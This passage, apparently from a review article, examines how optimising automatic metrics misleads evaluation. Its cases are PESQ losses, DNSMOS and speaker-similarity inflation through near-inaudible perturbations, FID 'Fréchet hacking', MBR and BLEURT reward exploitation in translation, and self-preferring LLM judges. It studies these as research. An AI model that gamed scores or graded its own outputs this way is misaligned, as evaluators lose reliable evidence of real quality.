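The trick works because PESQ matches loudness by adding up the squares of all the samples. One huge sample distorts that sum, so PESQ gets the recording's level wrong and greatly underestimates its noise. The click itself isn't penalised because the next step multiplies the first sample by zero. A more robust measure of loudness made the differentiable copy essentially immune, and the repaired copy still correlated at 0.973 with real PESQ scores. But the PESQetarian's artefacts exploited other weaknesses, and fixing a formula one fault at a time doesn't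 guarantee that further training won't exploit another.

The differentiable copy of PESQ also has faults. In another experiment, the researchers adjusted six recordings directly to improve the copy's score. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, but every other score got worse. For some recordings, the real PESQ eventually began to fall while the copy's score kept improving.

### PESQ in smaller doses

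Few developers would train on PESQ alone. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025), for example, adds both a PESQ loss and an SI-SDR loss to its main objective, and explains that the SI-SDR loss is there to limit the unnatural distortions caused by the PESQ loss. It is therefore more useful to know whether a modest PESQ term helps listeners.

De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested both kinds of substitute. For the differentiable copy they used SB-SGMSE+, a diffusion-based enhancer that some of them had helped to develop, with no PESQ loss, a medium weight or a high one. On "matched" recordings, from the same collection as the training data, the scores were:

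| PESQ loss | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | POLQA | DistillMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 19.43 | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 13.21 | 4.40 | 3.78 |
| High | 3.73 | 7.70 | 4.22 | 3.73 |
| Unprocessed noise | 1.97 | 8.44 | 3.23 | 3.64 |

DistillMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality without a clean reference. When DistillMOS had a high weight in the training loss, the trained model's output had a lower scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) than the noisy recordings it was supposed to clean.

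Twelve audio experts then sat in a soundproof booth and chose the better-sounding of two recordings, without knowing which model had produced which. Each judged 48 pairs, besides three practice pairs and five that tested their attention. For the three versions of SB-SGMSE+, the researchers summarised the choices with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each version a strength s such that

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

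The strengths were 0.534 without the PESQ loss, 0.371 with the medium weight and 0.095 with the high weight. These imply that listeners would choose the version without the PESQ loss over the medium-weight version about 59% of the time and over the high-weight version about 85% of the time, and would choose medium over high about 80% of the time. PESQ ranks the three versions in the opposite order.

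The second enhancer, SEMamba, was trained with a loss that included a network's prediction of PESQ. Removing this term barely changed the scores on matched recordings (PESQ was 3.35 without it and 3.42 with it). Overall, listeners preferred the version trained without it, by a margin that would arise by chance only 3% of the time.

On matched recordings, listeners had little preference between SEMamba's two versions, or between SB-SGMSE+ with no PESQ loss and with the medium weight. On a harder collection that neither enhancer had trained on, the models without the PESQ loss had win rates about 15 percentage points higher. SEMamba's PESQ loss even lowered PESQ there, from 2.21 to 2.16. The network that predicts PESQ had learned from the same limited recordings as the enhancer, and on the new collection it predicted an average of 1.75 for speech whose real score was 2.16.

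The experiment is small, and expert listeners may notice artefacts that other people wouldn't. It supports the conclusion that a strong PESQ loss harmed one enhancer and a weaker PESQ loss did not audibly improve either enhancer. It doesn't show that every loss derived from a perceptual score will fail.

### Scores that contain PESQ

Papers on speech enhancement often report PESQ alongside three composite scores: CSIG for speech distortion, CBAK for background noise and COVL for overall quality. Each is a weighted sum of simpler measures, including PESQ, with weights fitted to listeners' ratings.

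De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounted for 59% of the variation in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL across their models and test sets. With the high PESQ weight, SB-SGMSE+ therefore also improved on CSIG (from 4.03 to 4.69) and COVL (from 3.53 to 4.33). CBAK rose slightly even though its other main ingredient, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged over short segments, fell from 10.18 to 5.53 dB. A reader may take the four improved scores for separate pieces of evidence, although most of the improvement comes from PESQ.

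POLQA contains no PESQ term, but it is a poor check because it works in much the same way as PESQ and may well share some of its errors. It rated the medium PESQ weight above no PESQ loss on both collections, by 4.40 to 4.32 and by 3.13 to 2.98, whereas listeners tended to prefer no PESQ loss. The first pair of figures covers only 56% of the recordings, because POLQA needs a minimum length of speech. DistillMOS matched the listeners on SB-SGMSE+, but on the harder collection it gave the higher score to the SEMamba version that they liked less. SI-SDR matched the listeners' order throughout, probably partly by luck, since it takes no account of how hearing works.

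### Learned speech scores are exposed too

Training can also exploit a score learned from human ratings, even though such a score has no hand-written loudness step. *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (Klement, Masuyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to extract one person's speech from recordings of several people talking. The organisers' scores included DNSMOS, a network that predicts sound quality without a reference, and speaker similarity, which uses other networks to check whether the voice is the right one.

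The team from MERL, Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory, noticed that several entries on the leaderboard had a DNSMOS above 3.5, although clean studio recordings score about 3.2. It tested how far the scores could move without any real improvement by optimising a barely perceptible disturbance for each of its output recordings. DNSMOS rose from 2.83 to 4.18, and nothing else changed. When the team optimised for both DNSMOS and similarity, DNSMOS reached 4.07 and similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.99, while the rate of transcription errors stayed at 0.37.

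A second quality prediction that the team hadn't targeted stayed at 3.33 throughout. Similarity also stalled at 0.82 until the team targeted the Chinese voice network as well as the English one. A disturbance fitted to one network doesn't necessarily work on another, so checking with a network that wasn't targeted can sometimes reveal the problem.

These figures are an upper bound, because the team altered each recording separately instead of training a model to do so. When the team did train a model, the effect was milder. Adding the two scores to the loss raised similarity from 0.47 to 0.55, but the team heard no significant difference in the voices. Optimising similarity harder made the model produce sounds resembling the target speaker when nobody was talking. Klement and colleagues suspect that some competitors had exploited the scores unintentionally, and they advise the organisers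 to drop them from the ranking or replace them with scores that no entry has optimised. They judged the sound only by informal listening, but the main demonstration doesn't need a listening test, since a nearly inaudible change can't account for such a large gain in quality.

### What FID measures

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. The evaluator passes both through Inception-v3, an older network trained to recognise objects, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. FID treats the features of each set as a normal distribution and calculates the distance between the two distributions:

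FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated. μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. FID is zero when the averages and covariances agree, and lower is better.

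FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it doesn't measure whether any particular image is good. It is also unaffected by anything the Inception features don't record, and by any difference between the sets that leaves the features' averages and covariances unchanged.

### How FD-loss makes FID trainable

Every term in the formula has a gradient, but a reliable estimate of FID requires about 50,000 generated images, and computing gradients through all of them at every training step would take far too much computation. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, first tried estimating FID from the 1,024 images in each training batch. This made their generator worse, raising its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. The result is unsurprising, because 1,024 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features reliably.

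Their solution, FD-loss, uses many images for the statistics and only the current batch for the gradients. One version stores the features of recently generated images in a queue. The other keeps running averages:

μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch

M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch

Here μ is the average feature vector, M is the average of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose, and the covariance is Σ = M − μμᵀ. With β = 0.999, the current batch contributes only a thousandth of the statistics. The method treats the rest as constant and computes how changing the images in this batch would bring the overall statistics closer to those of the real images. The statistics of the real images are computed only once, before training starts.

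The same generator's FID then fell from 3.31 to 0.89 with a queue of 50,000 images and to 0.81 with running averages. The largest generators reached 0.72. FD-loss was an extra stage for all of them, after they had been trained by other means.

For comparison, real photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, the image collection used here, have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. By this score, the generated images resemble the training photographs more closely than other real photographs do. This is possible because FD-loss pulled the generator's averages and covariances towards those of the training set, while nobody selected the validation photographs to match them. But FID then indicates little about realism, since the people in Yang and colleagues' study still preferred the real photographs.

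### Better pictures with a worse FID

Nothing in the distance formula requires Inception, so Yang and colleagues also trained the generator on features from newer vision networks. They held one network, CLIP, out of training. To make the networks comparable, they divided each distance by the distance for real validation photographs:

FDr = FD(generated, training set) / FD(validation set, training set)

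A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as far from the training set as real validation photographs. FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over six networks.

| Networks used in training | FID | FDr on CLIP (held out) | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
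| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP made FID worse than before, yet the paper reports that objects in these images had better structure than in the images with the lowest FID. The researchers judged this from sample images, and their voting study didn't test it. The CLIP column supports their judgement, because CLIP wasn't used in training and its scores are also better for the images produced by training on these newer networks.

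In a deliberate stress test, the researchers raised the learning rate a hundredfold and optimised Inception-based scores. The resulting images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, yet FID improved from the original generator's 3.31 to 2.09, while FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

### Whether the new ratio stays independent

FDr⁶ revealed that failure because the stress test had optimised only Inception-based scores. But the main version of FD-loss trains on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, which also make up half of FDr⁶. Yang and colleagues recognise the danger and say they ran a human study partly to check whether they had merely found a broader score that could still be hacked.

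For the paper's best generator at the standard image size, FDr⁶, the average over six networks, fell from 6.87 to 1.89. The average over the three networks used in training fell from 7.65 to 1.09, and the average over the other three fell from 6.09 to 2.69. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to networks outside the loss, but FDr⁶ overstates the improvement on those networks.

The overstatement is large enough to change a ranking. Another generator, JiT-H, scored 2.65 after FD-loss, ahead of RAE-XL at 3.26. On the three networks that FD-loss hadn't used, RAE-XL was ahead, by 3.92 to 4.44, and it was also ahead on CLIP alone. Even this comparison isn't entirely neutral, because RAE-XL learns from a pretrained vision network, and a network held out for one method may have been used to build another.

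Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, use "Fréchet hacking" for cases where the distances used in training keep improving while image quality or distances computed with other networks stagnate or get worse. They trained a generator on Inception features alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. They also froze a generator and optimised a single noise pattern that was added to every image. The noise was plainly visible, but it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

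They report FD-r3, the average over the three networks that the main version of FD-loss leaves out (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). Their remedy, AdvFD, adds another network to the loss and keeps retraining it to find differences between real and generated images, while the generator is trained to remove them. The added network could increase the distance just by making all its features larger, since multiplying them by c multiplies the distance by c². AdvFD prevents this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have roughly the same spread.

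On one medium-sized generator, AdvFD lowered FD-r3 from 5.46 to 3.20. On the generator that was already best, the drop was much smaller, from 2.69 to 2.50. These results suggest that a loss that changes during training leaves fewer faults to exploit. But the paper reports no study with people, and FD-r3 may have partly influenced the method. The paper compares several weights for the new loss term, and its main results for the JiT generators use the weight with the best FD-r3.

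One of the paper's comparisons is weaker evidence of hacking than it looks. Training longer with ordinary FD-loss worsened FDr⁶ from 5.53 to 7.70, while FD-r3 hardly changed, from 8.45 to 8.63. The average over the three networks in the loss must then have risen from about 2.6 to 6.8. That average should have fallen if the generator had been exploiting those networks, so the longer run more likely became unstable.

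A network left out of the loss isn't necessarily independent of it. After training with FD-loss, the best generator had a ratio of 0.57 when measured with ConvNeXt, which would make its images closer to the training set than real photographs are. Measured with CLIP, the same images had a ratio of 5.77. ConvNeXt wasn't used in the training, but like Inception it is a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and it is probably insensitive to some of the same faults. An average that includes its ratio will therefore tend to overstate image quality.

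### Why one loss helped and the other did not

The human evidence for FD-loss is 2,929 votes cast by 17 people. For each vote, they compared two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same category and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. They preferred the FD-loss versions to the original generators in all three families of generator tested. The speech experiment had far fewer votes, but it tested one part of the loss by comparing models with and without it. The image experiment compared generators before and after an entire extra stage of training, with no control group given the same amount of extra training on a different loss. The votes therefore show that the extra stage helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the distance itself.

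FD-loss may also have had more to add than a PESQ term does. An enhancement network already learns from pairs of noisy and clean recordings, so its ordinary loss trains it to match a known right answer, and adding a PESQ term can move its output away from that answer. An image generator has no single right answer for each output, and its ordinary training works on individual images. FD-loss adds a direct comparison between the generated set of images and the real set.

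The effect also depends on how strongly the metric is optimised. A medium PESQ weight did little harm on familiar recordings, but a high one did a lot. FD-loss improved images at a low learning rate, but the stress test ruined them at a high one. Both findings fit the rise and fall in quality found with reward models, so the speech and image results may differ partly because they come from different points on similar curves. The generators that people voted on were also trained on three networks at once, which makes it harder to reduce the loss by exploiting a fault in one of them.

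The difference is probably not just that images are easier than speech. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) trained an enhancer on pairs of better and worse outputs, and 20 listeners generally preferred the result to the baseline on 23 of 30 recordings. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between* (2025) found that image metrics that do well on quality-assessment benchmarks often fail to improve images consistently when developers train on them. How well a score ranks existing outputs is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work as a loss.

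A more direct test of FD-loss would be to have people compare two versions of the same generator after equal training, one trained on Inception alone and the other on all three networks. For the best generator, the first version has a slightly better FID (0.72 versus 0.77), and the second has a much better FDr⁶ (1.89 versus 4.86).

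## Scores used to filter data, choose outputs or grade their own model

A score can distort an evaluation even if it is not part of the training loss. The most detailed evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers use automatic metrics at every stage of development and people also judge many of the entries in the field's yearly competition, WMT.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation model gives a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to get one translation out of it, takes the most probable next word at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks instead for the translation that is most like the others the model might have produced. "Risk" here means expected loss, and the model's own samples stand in for the correct translation, which nobody has. The procedure has three steps:

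1. Sample n candidate translations, y₁ to yₙ, of the sentence x.
2. Score each candidate with a metric M, using each of the other candidates in turn as the reference.
3. Average each candidate's scores and keep the candidate with the highest average.

U(yᵢ) = average over j ≠ i of M(x, yᵢ, yⱼ)

The German sentence "Er hat einen Kater" can mean that he has a hangover or that he has a tomcat. The model produces three candidates: (A) "He has a hangover", (B) "He is hung over" and (C) "He has a tomcat". Suppose the metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.3. The average similarity to the other two candidates is 0.70 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, so MBR keeps A.

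Suppose the metric has a fault that adds 0.3 whenever it scores C. C's average becomes 0.75, so C, which says the man has a tomcat, becomes the output. If the developer then grades the output with the same metric, this time against a human translation, the fault will probably raise C's score again.

### Twenty candidates, one metric

Pombal and colleagues, who gave the formulas for metric interference, tested this on English-to-Chinese translation. They sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation, and used different metrics to choose among them. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and chrF counts the shared character sequences. CometKiwi is related to COMET but needs no reference.

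| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Choosing outputs by COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point. In ordinary comparisons, a gain of that size predicts that people will prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF fell by 3.5 points. Choosing outputs by BLEURT raised BLEURT and lowered COMET.

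The table shows only that the size of the COMET gain can't be trusted. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference. Nobody rated these outputs, but earlier studies with human raters found that MBR usually beats greedy decoding. Better evidence against trusting such gains comes from WMT's 2024 competition, where a Tower-v2 entry that used MBR with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgement.

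*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) finds that a larger pool of candidates generally improves translations but also gives the procedure more chances to overfit to the metric's quirks. It reports this overfitting in every variant of MBR tested, and in summarisation.

### Filtering training data

Filtering training data with a metric affects the outputs less directly. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. xCOMET and MetricX are also neural metrics, used here in versions that need no reference translation.

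Filtering with CometKiwi improved all nine metrics in the comparison, raising COMET from 76.78 to 79.28, BLEURT from 59.71 to 62.73 and chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. The rise in chrF is good evidence that the model translated better, because chrF was not used in the filtering and works quite differently from a neural network. The other two filters also improved most scores. The two exceptions were slight drops in BLEURT with xCOMET's data and in chrF with MetricX's.

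The metrics were less useful for deciding which filter was best. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored highest on CometKiwi, and the same pattern held for xCOMET and MetricX. A developer who compared the three filters with any one of these metrics would therefore have chosen the filter based on that metric.

### Why a related metric is distorted too

Developers who know about interference usually select with one metric and report another. But neural translation metrics are trained on similar human ratings and often have similar designs. On individual sentences, COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75. Some of that correlation probably comes from shared errors, so selecting with one metric inflates the other's score too, as happens with two correlated judges.

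Pombal and colleagues compared COMET and chrF sentence by sentence. They first replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion-parameter one, an improvement that didn't involve optimising a metric. COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had got better or worse for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from MBR with COMET, the metrics agreed on about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even sentences whose chrF hadn't changed gained almost two COMET points on average.

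COMET shifted in the same way, but less, when BLEURT was used to choose the translations. English to Chinese was also the only one of four language pairs where MBR improved one of the two scores but not the other. On the other three, a developer who selected translations with COMET and checked them with BLEURT would have seen both scores rise, with no sign that part of the gain was spurious.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes more precautions by selecting with CometKiwi alone, evaluating with five other metrics, and having people rate the English-to-Japanese translations. Two of the five metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, are less independent of CometKiwi than the human ratings and the simple overlap metrics. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) recommends another remedy, selecting with a mixture of metrics so that the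 choice depends less on any one of them. Earlier translation research supports this approach.

### Predicting what the score should have been

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human ratings. It estimates the COMET score a system would have received without interference. They train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on translations that no metric helped to choose. The forest predicts each translation's COMET score from its scores on chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. They then apply it to translations from the system that used COMET. If a translation scores 90 on COMET but translations with similar scores on the other four metrics usually score 87, the corrected score is about 87.

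The correction's weakness is that three of its four inputs are neural metrics, and selecting with COMET has probably inflated their scores too. Pombal and colleagues hope that combining several metrics will dilute their separate biases, but this can't remove a bias that all of them share. The correction could also remove a real improvement if only COMET could detect it.

They tested it on the Tower-v2 entry from WMT's 2024 competition, using a measure called soft pairwise accuracy:

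SPA = average of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

For each pair of systems, p_human is the p-value for one system being better according to human ratings, and p_metric is the corresponding p-value according to the metric. A metric therefore scores lower for unjustified confidence as well as for ranking the two systems in the wrong order. The second column of results compares only Tower-v2 with three strong general-purpose models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

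| Score | All comparisons | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made no real difference over all comparisons, though it helped a little among the strong systems. Its effect also differed widely between languages. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for English to Japanese but fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for English to Ukrainian.

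Switching to a different metric didn't help either. COMET agreed with human judgments slightly better than MetricX or xCOMET did, even though COMET had chosen the translations. A metric used to choose outputs can still evaluate them better than a less accurate metric that played no part in the choice.

Some versions of MINTADJUST did much better. One that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations reached 0.8656. But this was the best of many versions compared on the same human ratings, so the result needs to be tested on another year's data. The experiment also corrected only one metric for one system.

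WMT's organisers have so far relied on people for the official ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their automatic ranking may favour entries that rerank their outputs with metrics. They had added GEMBA-ESA, which asks a language model to grade translations, partly to reduce this bias, but then found that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward. Professional annotators produced the official ranking (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Entrants still use automatic judges to choose outputs. For example, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an entry that has language models compare candidates in pairs and submits the one with the most votes.

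### BLEURT as a reward

Two studies trained translation models with BLEURT as the reward and came to very different conclusions. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) had a model generate ten candidates for each sentence, then trained it to make the candidate with the highest BLEURT score more likely and the one with the lowest less likely. All their models translated into English. For Japanese-to-English translation, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 and BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8.

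Shu and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare the BLEURT-trained model's translations with the original model's. Across three languages, the crowdworkers preferred the BLEURT-trained model on adequacy (whether the meaning is right) in 24% of comparisons and the original in 22%. On coverage (whether anything is missing), they preferred the BLEURT-trained model in 23% and the original in 17%. The two models tied on fluency. The researchers conclude that the training improved adequacy and coverage even though BLEU fell.

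The evidence for this is weak. The combined comparison has at most 150 sentences, so the lead is only about three sentences on adequacy and nine on coverage, which could easily be chance. A model trained on a smoothed version of BLEU beat the original more clearly on adequacy, by 26% to 16%, although it lost narrowly to the BLEURT-trained model in a direct comparison. The study does show that a large fall in BLEU needn't mean a large fall in quality.

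Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on BLEURT in six language directions. From English to German, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as variants of a garbled German hotel review that praised the location and the helpful staff. The two most frequent variants made up more than a third of the 3,003 test translations. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine.

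Yan and colleagues traced the review to the translation model's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT's high scores then reinforced them. Training on BARTScore, another neural metric, produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!".

The two studies conflict less than they seem. The BLEURT collapse occurred when Yan and colleagues translated from English into German and Chinese. When they translated into English, as Shu and colleagues did, training on BLEURT caused no collapse, and COMET scores rose along with BLEURT scores. The studies also used different versions of BLEURT and different training methods, so language may not be the whole explanation. Success in one language still doesn't show that the same reward is safe in another.

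### Metrics that amount to translation systems

BLEURT at least compares a translation with a human one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a metric without a reference has a more basic problem. It computes a score M(x, y) from the source x and the translation y, which are exactly what a translation system has. Anyone can therefore turn the metric into a translation system:

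g(x) = the y that maximises M(x, y)

By definition, no system can score higher than g on the metric M. Improving a system's score then means making it more like g, whether or not g translates well.

Prism-src is an explicit case of this, because its score is the average log-probability that a particular translation model gives to each word. When Deutsch and colleagues used that model to translate, it turned a German sentence about a man with a bad hangover into one in which he "has only one powerful cat". This translation scored −0.4 on Prism-src, while the correct human translation scored −1.6 (higher is better). All but one of the German-to-English systems in WMT's 2019 competition also scored above the human translations.

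COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, was less biased against human translations, but a developer could still exploit it. Deutsch and colleagues used it to rerank one system's German-to-English candidate translations. The selected translations scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, against 0.347 for the competition's best entry. They had no human ratings of these translations, but the translations were often average or worse on reference-based metrics. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how systems behave, but not to measure progress.

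The definition alone doesn't justify that advice. A bilingual person who compares a translation with its source also uses only x and y, and if M measured quality perfectly, g would be a perfect translator. The harm arises because the metric makes errors and developers can search for them on any sentence without needing a reference. A reference limits the damage because the highest-scoring output is then usually close to a good human translation, though not always, as the hotel review shows.

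Reference-free rewards are attractive for languages with few human translations to learn from, but they can give bad translations high scores. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, asked for a Chinese translation of an English sentence and scored several bad answers with MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Korean translation got −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. Training on such a score can lead a model to copy the source sentence.

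Their remedy gives the minimum reward to any output in the wrong language. For other outputs, it adds to MetricX a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match, which penalises additions and omissions. But the word-matching score rated words copied from the source too highly, so they added a program that detects mixed languages. They report large gains over an earlier model across 1,414 language directions. MetricX is both part of the reward and one of their test metrics, so a language-model judge, BLEU and their human evaluation give better evidence of those gains.

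Developers now often use general-purpose language models as reference-free judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well. Such a judge may still have a bias like the one Deutsch and colleagues found. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) considers whether its own judge penalises translations people write from scratch for being freer than edited machine translations, which stay close to the source. The paper can't rule out the simpler explanation that the edited translations were more polished.

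### Language models that grade their own answers

If a language model both writes answers and judges them, its score may favour its own. Win rates can't show this, because the best model should win often. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore kept each answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without knowing which model had written which. For every answer, the researchers calculated

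bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

A positive bias means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, with rank 1 being the best. All eight models had a positive bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average was 1.22. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. In simulated patient consultations, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

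The bias was just as large (1.26 places) when the judges had no list of criteria. Telling them who had written each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.09, so hiding the names does not prevent the bias. The models were probably responding to features such as style or preferred kinds of evidence.

The figures don't reliably show which judge is most biased. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 1 place, and it was 0.97. The figures also don't show which judges were right, because the doctors' review is incomplete and a model could in principle be correct about its own answer when the other seven are wrong.

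Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed that doubt by using tasks that a program can check. One was writing code that must pass a set of tests. Twelve models judged whether each program would pass each test, and the researchers looked only at tests that the program had in fact failed:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

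A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because its verdicts were 97% correct overall and a ratio of two small numbers can be very large. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but few were clearly above it.

HealthBench grades medical conversations out of 100 against criteria written by people. On this benchmark, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for how generously it graded models in general. That gap could easily decide which of two leading models ranks first. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher, while the Llama models showed no clear self-preference.

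A judge can also favour models related to it. On HealthBench, Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), on judges that handle both images and text, found self-preference in every model it tested. It also found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different models built on Qwen. In experiments by Pombal, Rei and Martins, replacing a single judge with a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

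### Self-preference or a shared blind spot

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for why models choose their own answers. A model tends to be a poor judge of questions that it can't answer, so it may choose its own wrong answer out of uncertainty. To test this, they took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured how often it chose its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's equally wrong answer to the same question and measured the rate again. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

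When this control was applied to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets, only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had favoured its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often. For Gemma 2 9B on general questions, about half of the original 43.5% remained after the control, so some self-preference is real.

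A score can be circular even when Roytburg and colleagues' control finds no self-preference. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, but they never both answer the same question correctly. The first model acts as judge. It rejects every wrong answer to the 50 questions it can answer, and accepts any answer to the other 50. It therefore gives itself 100 and the second model 50, although the two are equally accurate. The control would find no self-preference, because the judge would have accepted any model's wrong answers to the questions it couldn't answer.

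For a fair comparison, an evaluator has to know where a judge fails as well as whose answers it favours. The evaluator can have the judge answer questions with known answers, then show it other models' wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge catches a much smaller share of them on questions it got wrong itself than on questions it got right, it shouldn't grade its own model or a closely related one that is likely to fail on the same questions.

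## Fixed scores whose highest value is a poor answer

A written formula isn't biased towards any language model, and an evaluator who fixes it in advance can't adjust it to favour one method. But developers can still optimise for it, and the highest-scoring output possible may be one that nobody would want.

### A tutoring score that ignores sequence

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, studied whether AI tutors adapt their teaching to the learner. They gave a tutor a short description of a learner and asked it to plan five activities. For each activity, the tutor made five decisions, such as how complex the content should be and how much support to give, picking one of four options for each. The options for support ranged from directive guidance to leaving the learner largely independent.

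Their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index scores these 25 choices. Each description implies five conditions, including what the learner already knows and whether they are studying alone. Eleven tables, based on theories of learning, give the options values between −1 and +1 under each condition. A choice's score is the average of the two or three values that apply to it, and the index is the average of all 25 scores. The researchers fixed the tables before they scored any output.

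Suppose a plan had only two activities and one decision, which is how much support to give. Suppose also that, for a novice, directive guidance scores 0.8 in the tables and coaching scores 0.4.

| First activity | Second activity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Guidance | 0.8 |
| Guidance | Coaching | 0.6 |
| Coaching | Guidance | 0.6 |
| Coaching | Coaching | 0.4 |

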